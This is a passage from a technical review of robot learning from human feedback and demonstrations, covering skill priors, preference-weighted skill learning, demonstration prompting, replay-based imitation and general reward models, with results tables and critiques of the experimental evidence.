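A large and varied set of recordings contains many skills, but most of them are useless at any given moment. SPiRL therefore trains another network, the skill prior, to predict from the current state which codes occurred in similar situations in the recordings. If the gripper is holding a kettle, lifting is a likely skill and opening a microwave is not.

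To learn a new task, a policy chooses codes instead of motor commands. The robot carries out all the actions that a code decodes to, then the policy chooses again. Reinforcement learning maximises

$$J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \tilde{r}(s_t, z_t) - \alpha\, D_{KL}\big(\pi(z \mid s_t) \,\|\, p(z \mid s_t)\big)\Big]$$

where $\tilde{r}$ adds up the rewards earned during a skill, $\pi$ is the policy and $p(z \mid s_t)$ is the skill prior. The weight $\alpha$ sets how much the policy pays for departing from the prior.

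Real codes are continuous, but three options can illustrate the penalty. Suppose the gripper holds the kettle, and the prior gives lifting a probability of 69%, pushing 30% and aimless waving 1%. With $\alpha = 1$, a policy that always lifts has a penalty of $\ln(1/0.69)$, or about 0.4, while one that always waves has a penalty of 4.6. Waving would need about 4.2 more reward than lifting to make up the difference.

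The prior made a large difference in all three simulated tasks that Pertsch and colleagues tried. In a maze, SPiRL was the only method to reach the goal. Without the prior, the same skills mostly led to collisions with walls. In the other two tasks, the robot without the prior rarely stacked a block or moved the right object in the kitchen. The same prior also worked for three different goals in the maze. But someone still had to write a reward for each new task.

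### Bad recordings make bad skills

The encoder and decoder learn to reproduce every recording. If half of the recordings show random movement, the model uses part of its capacity to reproduce it, and the prior predicts it everywhere. In the kettle example, adding an equal amount of random movement raises the probability of waving to about 50% and lowers that of lifting to about 35%. The penalty for always waving falls to 0.7 and the penalty for always lifting rises to 1.1, so the prior now pushes the robot towards waving, which it used to discourage.

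Pertsch and colleagues measured this effect with their block-stacking robot. It stacked 3.5 blocks on average with clean recordings, 2.0 when 50% of the data was random, and 1.0 when 75% was random. The best other method stacked only 1.5 even with clean data. Mediocre recordings did less harm than random ones. In the maze, the researchers replaced the expert recordings with those of an imitator that hit a wall 2.5 times per attempt on average, and SPiRL still learned to reach a distant goal every time.

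### Labelling a tenth of the recordings

SkiP asks a teacher to look at 10% of the recordings and label each one as preferred or not. A classifier learns from these labels to estimate $P(\tau)$, the probability that the teacher would prefer trajectory $\tau$, and scores all the recordings, including those the teacher never saw. The skill model then trains on everything, but gives each recording a weight:

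$$w(\tau) = \exp\left(\frac{\log P(\tau)}{T}\right) = P(\tau)^{1/T}$$

The temperature $T$ sets how strongly the weights favour recordings that score well. At $T = 1$, classifier outputs of 0.9 and 0.1 give weights of 0.9 and 0.1. At $T = 0.5$, they give 0.81 and 0.01, so the better recording counts 81 times as much as the worse one instead of nine times. Wang and colleagues state their overall objective with $P(\tau)$ itself, which corresponds to $T = 1$.

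A long task needs many purposeful skills in a row, so even a moderate change in the prior matters. Suppose half of the recordings are purposeful and score 0.9, the other half are random and score 0.1, and the prior matches the weighted data exactly. The table gives the chance that a robot choosing skills from this prior picks five purposeful ones in a row.

| Weighting | Purposeful share of the weighted data | Five purposeful skills in a row |
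|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 3% |
| $T = 1$ | 90% | 59% |
| $T = 0.5$ | 98.8% | 94% |

A low temperature also makes the classifier's mistakes more harmful. A good recording that scores only 0.5 has a weight of 0.5 at $T = 1$ but 0.25 at $T = 0.5$. If the only recordings of a rare skill score this low, the robot may barely learn it.

### Comparing sequences of skills

The labels mark which movements are worth having but don't describe the new task. To teach the task, the teacher compares clips of the robot practising with its skills. SkiP learns its reward from these comparisons much as PEBBLE does, except that its reward network scores a state and a skill, while PEBBLE's scores a state and a single motor command.

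Each clip contains five skills of ten actions each, so one comparison covers 50 actions, enough to show the arm making progress. The network has to divide the credit for those 50 actions among only five decisions. Wang and colleagues also tried clips with other numbers of skills and found no effect on performance.

The comparisons came in batches of 128, one batch every 100,000 steps. A task that needs 1,000 comparisons therefore takes about eight batches, so the skills reduce the practice a new task requires but don't remove it.

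### The kitchen experiment

Wang and colleagues tested SkiP in a simulated kitchen with a seven-jointed arm. They mixed 601 expert trajectories with 601 from a random policy, and used 120 labels. Six new tasks each required one to three steps in sequence, from opening the microwave to combinations involving the kettle, a burner and a cabinet.

SkiP matched the final performance of an oracle on five of the six tasks. The oracle was SPiRL trained on the expert trajectories alone and given the true reward. SkiP needed 300 to 1,000 comparisons for most tasks, depending on their complexity, and tripling the number of labels made little difference.

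Two other methods did worse on most tasks, although both learned from the clean expert data. One copied the expert actions and then used PEBBLE-style comparisons of single motor commands. The other had the true reward and a prior over single actions. This is good evidence that the skills themselves help, because the second method had better data and a perfect reward but still did worse on most tasks when choosing one action at a time.

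Wang and colleagues also removed each use of human feedback in turn. When they trained the skills on all 1,202 trajectories without weights, the robot solved none of the six tasks, even with the same kind of comparisons later. In another test, they replaced the comparisons with a success signal learned from the same number of yes-or-no answers about whether a skill had completed a step of the task. The robot did worse on five of the six tasks. Early in practice, almost every answer is no, but the teacher can still rank the failures by comparing them.

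The failure without labels looks more severe than SPiRL's drop from 3.5 blocks to 2.0 with the same share of random data. The tasks differ, and SPiRL used the true reward, while the kitchen robot had to learn one from comparisons of its own behaviour. Noisy skills may therefore have made exploration harder and also given the teacher behaviours that differed little in quality. The experiment doesn't separate these two effects.

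### An easy sorting problem

These recordings are easier to classify from 120 labels than most real data would be. Random motion jitters without going anywhere, while an expert's arm moves smoothly towards an object, so a small classifier can probably separate them almost perfectly. If so, the weights do little more than remove the bad half of the recordings. Discarding every trajectory that scores below 0.5 might have worked as well, but neither of the two ablations tests this.

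Recordings from a real workplace would rarely divide so cleanly into good and bad. A trainee might open the microwave well and then knock over the kettle, but the teacher gives the whole trajectory one label. Two competent operators might use different movements, and a teacher might mark one as bad because it looks unfamiliar. SkiP's soft weights could help in such cases, but the experiment doesn't include any.

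The teacher was also a program. It had access to which trajectories were random, and it compared clips by how much each one reduced the kitchen's distance from its finished state. If one clip reduced that distance from 2.0 to 1.5 and another from 0.8 to 0.6, the program labeled the first as better, even though the second ended closer to success. A person watching the clips would have to compare progress at two different stages of the task, which is much harder than measuring the distance.

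Each result comes from three training runs in one simulated kitchen. The results support the claim that a few labels can make skill learning work despite a large amount of random data. They provide little evidence about how well this works when people sort ordinary recordings of uneven quality.

### Reusing skills from ten demonstrations

A teacher who can demonstrate the new task may not need a reward. *Hierarchical Few-Shot Imitation with Skill Transition Models* (Hakhamaneshi, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) presents FIST, which learns skills much as SPiRL does but chooses each skill based on where the robot should be next. Its network takes the current state and a state ten steps ahead, and predicts the skill that leads from one to the other.

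FIST takes the future state from the demonstrations. At each step, it finds the demonstrated state closest to the robot's current one and looks ten steps further along that demonstration. It then picks a skill to get there, executes one action and repeats the search. If the robot drifts off course, the next search gives it a new target on a demonstrated path. FIST measures closeness with a learned distance, which is small when the robot can get from one state to the other in ten steps.

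In the kitchen, the researchers removed every recording that involved a particular object, then gave ten demonstrations of a four-step task that included it. Updating FIST's networks on these demonstrations took less than ten minutes, and FIST then attempted the task without practice. The table gives the average number of steps completed in the right order, out of four. The SPiRL column shows results for a version the researchers adapted to learn from demonstrations.

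| Object missing from the recordings | Its place in the task | FIST | FIST without the update | FIST without the recordings | SPiRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microwave | First | 2.3 | 0.0 | 0.7 | 2.3 |
| Kettle | Second | 3.5 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.9 |
| Top burner | Third | 3.6 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 2.1 |
| Sliding cabinet | Third | 4.0 | 2.0 | 0.8 | 3.3 |

Without the update, the robot completed every step before the unfamiliar object and then stopped. The robot therefore learns the familiar skills from the old recordings and the missing one from the ten demonstrations. Ten demonstrations were far too few without the recordings. When the recordings already covered every step, FIST completed between 3.8 and 4.0 steps with a single demonstration and no update.

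FIST has no protection against bad recordings. In a maze task with a four-legged robot, many recordings showed the robot falling over. FIST reached the goal in only 21% to 32% of attempts, and the robot fell in the same way when it failed. Hakhamaneshi and colleagues suggest that a person could check the extracted skills, much as SkiP's labels do. FIST needs someone who can perform the task, but the robot doesn't have to practise. SkiP's teacher only has to judge clips but must wait for the robot to practise. Like SkiP, FIST ran only in simulation.

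Later work has made skills easier to organise but has not solved the problem of demonstration quality. *EXTRACT* (2024) uses a vision-language model to group recordings of similar behaviour into skills, and reports that learning new tasks is more efficient with these skills than with recordings cut at random. It still assumes that the demonstrations contain meaningful behaviour.

### Learning the skills themselves from comparisons

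SkiP's labels can only change the weight of recorded movements. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (Lin and Brown, 2026) describes a method that learns the skills from comparisons between clips. The method assumes that many people made these comparisons with different goals in mind but agree on what is unsafe. One person may want a robot to run fast and another slowly, while neither wants it to enter a forbidden area.

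An encoder takes a set of comparisons from one person and infers a code that represents what that person wants. The algorithm learns a reward that depends on the code, then trains a policy to earn high reward for each code, and these policies are the skills. For a new task, another policy chooses among the codes to maximise a hand-written task reward that doesn't include safety. Since every skill should avoid what everyone disliked, a combination of them should avoid it too.

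Lin and Brown prove that the comparisons contain this shared judgement if the penalty for unsafe behaviour is large enough. Suppose clips last ten steps and personal rewards range from −1 to 1 per step. A safe clip then scores at least −10. With a penalty of 21, an unsafe clip scores at most 10 − 21 = −11, so everyone prefers the safe one, whatever their goal. With a smaller penalty, some people might prefer a slightly unsafe clip that brings them a large gain.

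In six simulated environments, the two versions of the method earned 92% and 93% of the reward of an oracle that knew the safety rule, and committed 2% to 3% as many violations as a policy trained on the task reward alone. A simpler approach, which learns one reward from everyone's comparisons and averages it with the task reward, earned 82% with 5% as many violations. When one group supplied ten times as much data as the others, the skill-based method's performance hardly changed, but the simpler approach did worse because its learned reward favoured that group's goals.

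This goes further than sorting expert motion from random motion, because the recordings came from both safe and unsafe versions of trained agents. But a program again made the comparisons, nothing ran on a real robot, and the new task needed a written reward. When the researchers reversed some of the comparisons at random, the robot became less safe but earned almost as much reward, so its task performance would not reveal the problem.

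### Correcting a pretrained policy

Much recent work starts from a vision-language-action model instead of extracting separate skills. This is a large network that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot movements. It has already learned how to move from recordings of many robots, so human feedback only has to adjust it.

Comparing actions is awkward here because a robot that has knocked over a cup can't return to exactly the same situation to try another action. In *Robotic Policy Learning via Human-assisted Action Preference Optimization*, Xia, Yang and colleagues (2025) instead have a person watch the robot and take control when it runs into trouble. The algorithm marks the person's corrections as desirable and the ten actions before the takeover as undesirable. It then makes desirable actions more likely and undesirable ones less likely, while keeping the model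 close to its starting point.

This method gets feedback from takeovers the person would make anyway, but the ten-action rule is crude. If the mistake began three actions before the takeover, the rule also penalizes seven reasonable actions. Xia and colleagues report steadier improvement than with imitation or other preference methods on four simulated tasks. They used 50 trajectories with human help per task, after training the model on 300 expert demonstrations, so the method refines a competent policy rather than teaching a task from a few signals.

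### Comparisons with reasons on a real arm

Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, use human comparisons to teach a real Franka arm. Their teachers watch two complete attempts side by side and compare them on several named qualities, such as speed, hygiene or how well the toast lies on the plate. A single overall choice can be hard to make if, for example, the robot grabs the toast with its bare gripper fingers in one attempt, and uses the spatula properly but drops the toast in the other. Showing complete attempts avoids comparing clips from different stages of a task.

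A reward model based on a vision-language model learns to score an attempt on any named quality. The algorithm then scores every recording and adds the scores to the written instruction. For example, a recording of toast handled with bare fingers might have the instruction "put the toast in the plate" and a low score for hygiene. Bad recordings stay in the data, labeled with their flaws. A pretrained policy called π0.5 learns to reproduce each recording given its scores, and at run time the user asks for high scores.

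The table compares this method with learning from one overall comparison per pair and with imitating the original demonstrations plus the robot's successful attempts. Each success rate comes from 20 attempts. Because the researchers' own method collects several answers about each pair, they compensated in the column with extra pairs by collecting 800 to 1,625 overall comparisons per task.

| Task | Pairs compared | Several qualities | One overall choice, same pairs | One overall choice, extra pairs | Imitating successes |
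|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting a table | 325 | 94% | 64% | 77% | 65% |
| Plating toast | 295 | 70% | 0% | 10% | 30% |
| Folding shorts | 239 | 55% | 25% | 30% | 25% |
| Putting a cube in a chosen bowl | 250 | 81% | 43% | 19% | 29% |
| **Average** | | **75%** | **33%** | **34%** | **37%** |

The average gain is large, but with 20 attempts the lead in folding shorts could be chance. People also took about half as long per answer when they gave several answers per pair. Learning from overall comparisons did no better on average than imitating successes. This raises a concern about SkiP, because its simulated teacher gave one overall answer and never had to weigh competing criteria, such as hygiene and dropped toast.

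In one simulated experiment relevant to SkiP's weighting, Torne and colleagues used the same reward model to weight recordings by their scores instead of adding the scores to the instruction. On a task of putting two objects away in order, weighting succeeded 18% of the time, against 84% with the scores in the instruction. The data contained few complete successes, so there were few good recordings to weight heavily. SkiP had 601 expert trajectories, and its approach may depend on having many of them.

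These experiments avoid two of SkiP's limits, since people made the comparisons and a real robot arm carried out the tasks. The recordings also varied in quality and strategy instead of dividing into expert and random. But the researchers list preference collection among their own contributions, so the teachers may have been the people who designed the method. The researchers also chose the qualities in advance for three of the four tasks. Teachers wrote their own only for the toast task, producing 41 different labels.

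Each task also takes more human work than in SkiP. The toast task used more than 1,400 separate answers about 295 pairs, plus 148 demonstrations and 128 robot attempts. The cube task started without demonstrations but needed 400 attempts. Each task had its own comparisons, and the experiments don't test whether comparisons from one task reduce the number needed for the next.

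## Giving the robot a demonstration as a prompt

FIST could attempt a familiar kitchen task from one demonstration without changing its networks, but it needed a short round of training for an unfamiliar object. A demonstration prompt, which the policy receives as an input alongside its camera image, is meant to avoid that training.

### From new weights to a new input

Robot learning had both kinds of method by 2017, as Patel and colleagues recount. *One-Shot Visual Imitation Learning via Meta-Learning*, by Finn, Yu and colleagues, applies MAML to copying actions. Given one demonstration $D$ of a new task, the algorithm takes an inner step on it before the robot acts:

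$$\theta_D = \theta - \alpha \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(\theta; D), \qquad a \sim \pi_{\theta_D}(a \mid o)$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far the policy's actions are from the demonstrated ones, and $o$ is the current observation. *One-Shot Imitation Learning*, by Duan, Andrychowicz and colleagues, leaves the weights alone and gives the policy the demonstration as an extra input:

$$a \sim \pi_\theta(a \mid o, D)$$

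In both methods, training on many tasks prepares the network to use a single demonstration. The methods differ in where the robot stores the new information, which, as Huang and colleagues point out, determines how much work it takes to acquire a task, how long the robot retains it and how it resets. Adapted weights hold the task until someone restores the old ones, while a prompt works immediately and only until someone removes it. Neither method infers a reward that the robot could use to improve through practice.

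### Goal or motion

Suppose a robot receives a demonstration of someone putting a mug on a shelf and then does the same. It may have inferred the goal, copied the motion, or guessed the task from the mug and shelf alone.

To rule out guessing, Huang and colleagues suggest changing the demonstration and nothing else. If the robot does the same thing after a demonstration of putting the mug in the sink, it isn't using the demonstration. To tell whether the robot has inferred the goal or is copying the motion, the experimenter can change the scene so the demonstrated movement no longer works, for instance by putting a box in the mug's path. A robot that copies the motion will hit the box, while one that has inferred the goal can go around it. The maze experiment with the moved barrier tested learned rewards in much the same way.

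Inferring only the goal can also be a mistake. The teacher may have lifted the mug by its handle because the mug was hot, and a robot that learned only where to put the mug might grip it by the rim.

### How the policy reads a demonstration

Patel and colleagues' Behavior Prompting Policy (BPP) divides the demonstration into chunks. Each chunk contains one camera image, the robot's joint or gripper position at that moment, and all the actions up to the next chunk. The images are usually a second apart, so a 12-second recording with ten actions a second would become 12 chunks of ten actions each. The network compresses each chunk into a single code, which keeps the image together with the actions that followed it.

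When the robot acts, the network compares its current view with every chunk and gives each one a score $s_i$. An operation called attention turns the scores into weights:

$$w_i = \frac{\exp(s_i)}{\sum_j \exp(s_j)}$$

Suppose a demonstration of someone drawing a house is split into three chunks, which show the walls, the roof and the door. The robot has drawn the walls, and its view matches the start of the roof chunk best. If the scores are 1, 4 and 2, the weights are about 4%, 84% and 11%, so most of the information passed on comes from the roof chunk.

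A second network, the action decoder, uses diffusion to turn this information and the current view into movement. It starts with a random sequence of future actions and removes the noise over several steps. Diffusion suits tasks with more than one good movement. If the robot passes to the left of an obstacle in some recordings and to the right in others, a network that predicts a single best guess may steer between the two paths, toward the obstacle, while diffusion can produce a path on one side.

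During training, the algorithm picks one recording as the prompt and has the network predict the actions in other recordings of the same task. The objects are in different places in each recording, so copying the prompt's actions would produce wrong predictions. Nobody has to mark which moments correspond across recordings, and any collection with several demonstrations per task can be used.

### Drawing from one example

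In the main simulated experiment, a program made the 2,000 training figures by joining lines, ovals and curves, and a person made the 50 test figures. The angle of the drawing board differed between the prompt and the robot's attempt. Patel and colleagues measured error by the Chamfer distance, which averages how far each point of one drawing is from the nearest point of the other.

On new figures, BPP's error was 3.43 pixels, 80.7% lower than that of a policy with the same action decoder that was given only a picture of the finished drawing. The picture already showed the whole goal, so the improvement must have come from showing BPP how to draw it.

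In the physical version, a robot arm holding a marker learned from 1,000 figures. People demonstrated 200 of them with a handheld gripper, and a scripted robot drew the other 800. On six new figures, with ten attempts at each, the error was 47.9% lower than with a goal image. This probably understates the difference, because the goal-image policy often scribbled unrecognisable strokes over the right area, which the Chamfer distance penalises only moderately.

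Patel and colleagues also compared prompts with written instructions on simulated tabletop tasks. In one set, the robot had to pick up one of two identical bowls and put it in one of nine places. It had practised each pick-up and each placement, but never the ten tested combinations. BPP's success rate was 13.2% higher than that of a policy with written instructions. In another set, the robot had to chain two familiar actions, such as opening a drawer and then moving a bottle. BPP's advantage was 10.7% when the training data included the later action in the scene left by the earlier one, and 20.8% when it didn't. On the original benchmark, where the test tasks also appear in training, the two policies averaged 97.5% and 96.2%, so a prompt adds little when written instructions already make a familiar task clear.

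### Variety matters more than repetition

With a fixed total number of demonstrations, BPP copied new figures better after training on a few demonstrations of many figures than on many demonstrations of a few. It could copy new figures only after training on a large variety, and its error kept falling until about 1,000 training figures. The tabletop tasks needed only a few hundred. A policy trained on figures with one to three parts did poorly on complicated new ones.

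This is probably because training favours the easiest way to use the prompt. With three tasks, the network only has to identify which one the prompt shows, and almost any difference between the recordings is enough, including their length. With 2,000 figures, memorising them all becomes harder than following the prompt, and a policy that follows the prompt can also draw figures that were not in its training data. Extra demonstrations of the same figure at other angles help the network handle rotated boards, but they don't train it to rely more on the prompt.

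Patel and colleagues tested the low-variety case on a real two-armed robot that had learned only three ways to fold a sweater. Every attempt began with the sweater spread flat, so the robot could not tell from the scene which fold to make. They tested each method 25 times on each fold.

| Fold | Written instruction | Demonstration prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Left sleeve | 96% | 76% |
| Right sleeve | 100% | 100% |
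| Bottom up | 100% | 60% |

The difference on the left sleeve could be chance, but the difference on the bottom fold is too large for that. In all ten failures on the bottom fold, the robot made movements from another task. Six times it folded the right sleeve, and four times it grasped the bottom correctly with one arm while the other arm folded the left sleeve. It could perform the movements but had misread the demonstration. BPP therefore partly failed the test of swapping demonstrations in a fixed scene, even on folds from its own training data. Unlike short instructions, recordings differ in irrelevant ways, such as their duration and how the sweater lay, and Patel and colleagues suspect that these differences obscured which fold the prompt showed.

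### What the prompt contributes

The attention weights show which part of the demonstration the policy is using. As the policy drew, its attention moved through the prompt in step with its progress. When the researchers erased part of the drawing, its attention jumped from chunk 11 back to chunk 7, which matched what was left on the board, and then moved forward again. In the tabletop tasks, its attention went from one event to the next, such as the next object to grasp or the place to put it down.

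Patel and colleagues then removed parts of the prompt. Without the images, the policy could not find its place in the demonstration. Without the actions, it could still follow the images but copied new figures less accurately. Using fewer than one image per second also reduced performance. Removing the cursor's recorded position made no difference, because the images already showed it. Other changes affected performance on new figures as follows.

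| System | Error in pixels |
|---|---|
| BPP | 3.43 |
| BPP, prompt slowed by a quarter | 3.64 |
| BPP, random jitter added to the prompt | 3.69 |
| BPP, three pauses added to the prompt | 4.26 |
| BPP with ordinary regression instead of diffusion | 4.84 |
| ICRT | 5.07 |

In drawing, BPP follows the demonstrated motion, adjusted to the angle of the board, which is appropriate because a figure consists of its strokes. The experiments give weaker evidence that it follows goals. In the tabletop tasks, the policy attended to events instead of continuous movement, which suggests that it was following a series of subgoals, but the prompt and the attempt always had the same objects in the same kind of scene. Placing an obstacle across the demonstrated route would test whether BPP can pursue a subgoal when the demonstrated movement to it fails.

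### ICRT and GEN-1.5

ICRT, which Letian Fu and colleagues published before BPP, puts the demonstration and the robot's own attempt into one long sequence and predicts what comes next. It showed that a real robot could follow raw demonstrations of new tasks without changing the policy's weights. Its training data had 1,098 recordings of 29 tasks, built from six basic movements. With so few movements, success on a new task may only mean that the policy recognised which of the six to use and on which object. Demonstrating different movements on the same object would test whether the policy can recognise which movement to use. Demonstrating a seventh kind of movement would test whether it can learn a new one from a prompt.

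Patel and colleagues attribute most of BPP's advantage over ICRT in drawing to diffusion, which accounts for about 86% of it based on the figures in the table. ICRT also keeps its whole attempt in the sequence, which is a disadvantage when something unexpected happens. When the researchers reverted the canvas to an earlier state partway through, ICRT's error rose by 10.5 pixels, compared with 5.5 for BPP.

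In August 2026 the robotics company Generalist reported in *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* that people could prompt its model with a demonstration, though nobody had trained the model for this. The model had learned for more than eight months from recordings of physical work in homes, warehouses and factories. It keeps the last 30 seconds of experience as input. To prompt it, a person puts a demonstration of 3 to 12 seconds into that window, and the model continues from there.

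Generalist reports an average success rate of 59% over ten short tasks from one demonstration, with a standard deviation of 10 points. When it instead trained the model for ten gradient steps on five minutes of data per task, or about 50 demonstrations, the average rose to 83%, with a standard deviation of 9 points. The ten steps changed the weights by less than 0.15%, and the company compares this training to reminding the model of something it nearly knows. The announcement doesn't say how many attempts the results represent. *Watch Once, Learn Fast* (Harvey, 2026), a trade press article, repeats the results without an independent check and notes that a prompted skill doesn't last because prompting doesn't change the weights.

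GEN-1.5 does more than repeat recorded commands. It could sometimes follow a demonstration by a person's bare hands, which provides no robot commands to copy, and it could follow a demonstration from a simulator although its training included no simulated data. Given separate demonstrations of unzipping a pouch and taking money out of it, GEN-1.5 did both in order, adding movements in between that neither recording contained.

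None of this shows how much the model inferred from the demonstration, because it might unzip a closed pouch or take money out of an open one without being shown. Generalist gives no success rate for the same scenes without a prompt, or with a prompt for a different task. If the model unzips the pouch 50% of the time without a demonstration, a 59% success rate with one is much weaker evidence of inference than if it never does.

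### Aligning the gripper and replaying the motion

A much simpler method deliberately copies the demonstrated motion and needs no policy network. *On the Effectiveness of Retrieval, Alignment, and Replay in Manipulation* (Di Palo and Johns, 2023) divides the problem into what to do with an object, where to do it and how. The robot retrieves a suitable demonstration, moves its gripper to the matching position relative to the new object, and replays the recorded movement.

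The largest test of this idea comes from Dreczkowski, Vitiello and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Thousand Tasks in a Day*. Their system, MT3, stores all its demonstrations. Given a written task such as "open bottle", it finds the demonstrations of that skill and picks the one whose object is closest in shape and position to the one on the table. It then estimates the rotation and shift $T_\Delta$ that would carry the demonstrated object onto the new one, and applies the same change to the gripper's starting pose:

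$$T_{\text{new}} = T_\Delta \, T_{\text{demo}}$$

Suppose the demonstration began with the gripper 10 cm to the right of a mug, and the new mug is 30 cm further to the right and turned a quarter turn anticlockwise. The gripper should then start 10 cm behind the new mug, as seen by a camera facing the table from the front. The robot can plan any safe path to that point, because only the final position matters. It then replays the recorded velocities relative to the gripper, so a movement towards the old mug becomes a movement towards the new one. It doesn't use the camera during the replay.

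The researchers first ran 3,450 attempts on a real Sawyer arm to find out which parts of the method help. They compared replay with neural policies that learned the alignment, the interaction or both, and with a single policy for the whole movement. MT3 did better with three demonstrations per task than every alternative did with 50. With fewer than ten demonstrations per task, methods that separated alignment from interaction needed about a tenth as much data as the single policy.

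The single policy improved faster as the data grew, and it benefited from variety, as BPP did. It did about as well with 150 demonstrations spread over 50 tasks as with 600 demonstrations of 12 tasks. Dreczkowski and colleagues expect it to overtake MT3 with enough data. They didn't compare MT3 with a large pretrained policy, so MT3's advantage applies to robots that learn from their own small collection of demonstrations.

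They then taught MT3 1,000 tasks involving 402 objects, with one demonstration each, which took 17 hours to record. They tested it twice on each of these tasks and on each of 100 further tasks with new objects, for a total of 2,200 attempts. MT3 succeeded in 78.25% of attempts on the taught tasks and 68% of those on the new ones. The table was cluttered and the lighting varied, but the objects were rotated by at most 45 degrees, compared with 180 in the earlier experiments.

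An evaluator traced 22.3% of the failures on taught tasks to choosing the wrong demonstration, 23.9% to misjudging the object's pose and 19.5% to failing to separate the object from the background. Another 20.2% came from tasks where the robot was already holding something, often because its grip differed from the one in the demonstration. Small parts caused errors even in easy tasks. For example, the system sometimes overlooked a kettle's spout, turned the gripper 180 degrees and grasped at the wrong side.

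MT3 does not infer the goal of a task, so it can fail when a new object differs from the recorded one. In a card-swiping task, it could line the gripper up with a new cash register as a whole, but the card slot was in a different place, so the replayed swipe missed and the robot could not detect the failure. If the right movement lies between two recorded ones, MT3 replays one of the two. However, a person can predict what it will do, and can stop it before it moves if the estimated pose looks wrong. A new task requires only another recording.

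Two other systems apply alignment and replay to harder tasks. In *One-Shot Dual-Arm Imitation Learning*, Wang and Johns (2025) used cameras to align two arms before replay and taught a real robot six coordinated tasks with one demonstration each. *Annotation-Free One-Shot Imitation Learning for Multi-Step Manipulation Tasks* (2025) divides a longer demonstration into subtasks. The robot adjusts its position until the view from its wrist camera matches a key image from the demonstration, replays that subtask, and aligns itself again for the next. Each alignment corrects accumulated errors, but the movement between alignments is still fixed.

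### A general model directs the robot

By late 2026, researchers were also giving demonstrations to general-purpose vision-language models that had no training as robot policies. *In-Context Robot Learning with VLM Agents* (Cheng, Yi and colleagues, 2026) describes one such system, GPT-Policy. It gives the model GPT-6 Astra a written task, key frames from a demonstration and the robot's current camera images. The model outputs an action, such as moving the gripper to a certain position. Ordinary control software works out the joint movements, carries them out if the arm can reach the target, and returns new images, which the model uses to choose its next action.

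The researchers ran each condition three times on real robots.

| Task | No demonstration | Human video | Robot video | Robot video and recorded actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picking up a red towel | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 | | |
| Picking up a notebook | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 | | |
| Unscrewing a bottle cap | 0 of 3 | | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Removing and reinserting a plug | 0 of 3 | | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 |

Three attempts are too few to establish any single comparison, but the robot succeeded in four of six attempts with a human video and none of six without one, which suggests that the video helps. The plug result is also uncertain, because the paper reports two successes with recorded actions in its table but none in its text.

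The written task stated the goal in every condition, so the videos can only have helped by showing how to reach it. A human video contains no gripper positions, so the model must have learned something more general than a motion from it, such as where to grasp the towel. A direct test would be to show the model a video of an unusual but workable grasp and see whether the robot adopts it. With recorded actions, the robot's posture during the bottle task came closer to the demonstrated one. This fits the result for BPP, where images conveyed the sequence and actions improved the details. The method is slow, taking about 19 minutes per attempt at the towel task with the video, and the robot's two arms repeatedly collided.

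### Rehearsing before the attempt

Fang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *World In-Context Learning for Agentic Robot Manipulation*, doubt that a demonstration from another scene is enough, because it can't show what will happen in the current one. Their system, RoboScript, uses a general model to turn the demonstration into written notes on each object's role, the order of steps, and where to grasp and place objects relative to each other. The model then practises the task in a simulator. After a failure, it revises the notes and keeps the revision only if a new attempt succeeds. An automatic check rejects notes that contain fixed coordinates, so the model can't just store the demonstrated path.

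On 50 simulated two-armed tasks, RoboScript succeeded in 83.4% of 1,000 attempts with one demonstration per task. The best trained policy reached 61.7% with 50 demonstrations per task. Nearly all of the difference came from scenes with altered lighting, textures and clutter, which neither system had practised on. In plain scenes, RoboScript scored 83.6% and the trained policy scored 81.5%.

The researchers separated the effect of the demonstration from that of rehearsal on ten tasks, with 200 attempts per condition.

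| What the model had | Success |
|---|---|
| Demonstration and rehearsal | 78.5% |
| Notes from the demonstration, no rehearsal | 69.0% |
| Demonstration shown during the attempt, no rehearsal | 67.5% |
| Written instruction only | 68.0% |

Without rehearsal, adding a demonstration to the instruction did not help. In a separate run that relearned all the notes, rehearsal reached 86.0% with a demonstration and only 56.5% without one, so the demonstration mattered as a starting point for practice. The first result seems to conflict with the results of Cheng and colleagues, but the instruction-only model in RoboScript already had a set of movement skills, which a coding model had written from demonstrations of all 50 tasks before any of these tests. Those demonstrations had already supplied much of the information about how to do the tasks, which in GPT-Policy came from the videos.

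RoboScript doesn't copy the demonstrated motion. In about half of its successful grasps, it used the other arm from the one in the demonstration. After an adapter converted its notes for a real robot with a different build, it succeeded in 30 of 40 attempts on four tasks. However, it can misjudge the goal. When the task was to put a stapler on a mat, the model stopped as soon as the stapler overlapped the mat, while the benchmark required it to lie fully inside. A note added during rehearsal corrected this and raised success from four attempts in ten to nine in ten. The single demonstration was compatible with both goals, and only the simulator's success signal could show which one was correct. RoboScript did just as well when Fang and colleagues withheld the true object positions and the explanations of failures, but they kept the success signal. Someone still has to write a program that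 recognises success for each task before the robot can rehearse it.

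## Reward models trained once and used on many tasks

A general reward model could replace the hand-written success checks that RoboScript relied on. It takes a video of a robot and a written instruction, and scores the robot's progress. Researchers usually build one by fine-tuning a vision-language model on robot videos. FLO and few-shot preference learning adjust the weights of their reward models for every new task, but a general reward model can keep the same weights. A new task may therefore need only a one-sentence instruction, sometimes with a few demonstrations or a small set of comparisons.

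The main obstacle is a shortage of failed attempts to learn from. Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues note in *ROBOREWARD* (2026) that most large robot datasets consist mainly of successful demonstrations. A model trained only on these can do well by steadily raising its score as the video goes on, whatever the robot does.

### Playing a success backwards

*ReWiND* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) trains a network to predict progress on a task from a video and an instruction. In a demonstration with $T$ frames, the target for frame $t$ is $t/T$. When the video and the instruction belong to different tasks, the target is 0 for every frame. To create examples of failure without recording any, the researchers play part of a demonstration in reverse. For example, reversing the frames in which a gripper grasps a cup makes it look as though the gripper dropped the cup.

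Suppose a demonstration has ten frames. The algorithm stops it halfway, at frame 5, and then plays three frames in reverse.

| Position in the new video | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original frame | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
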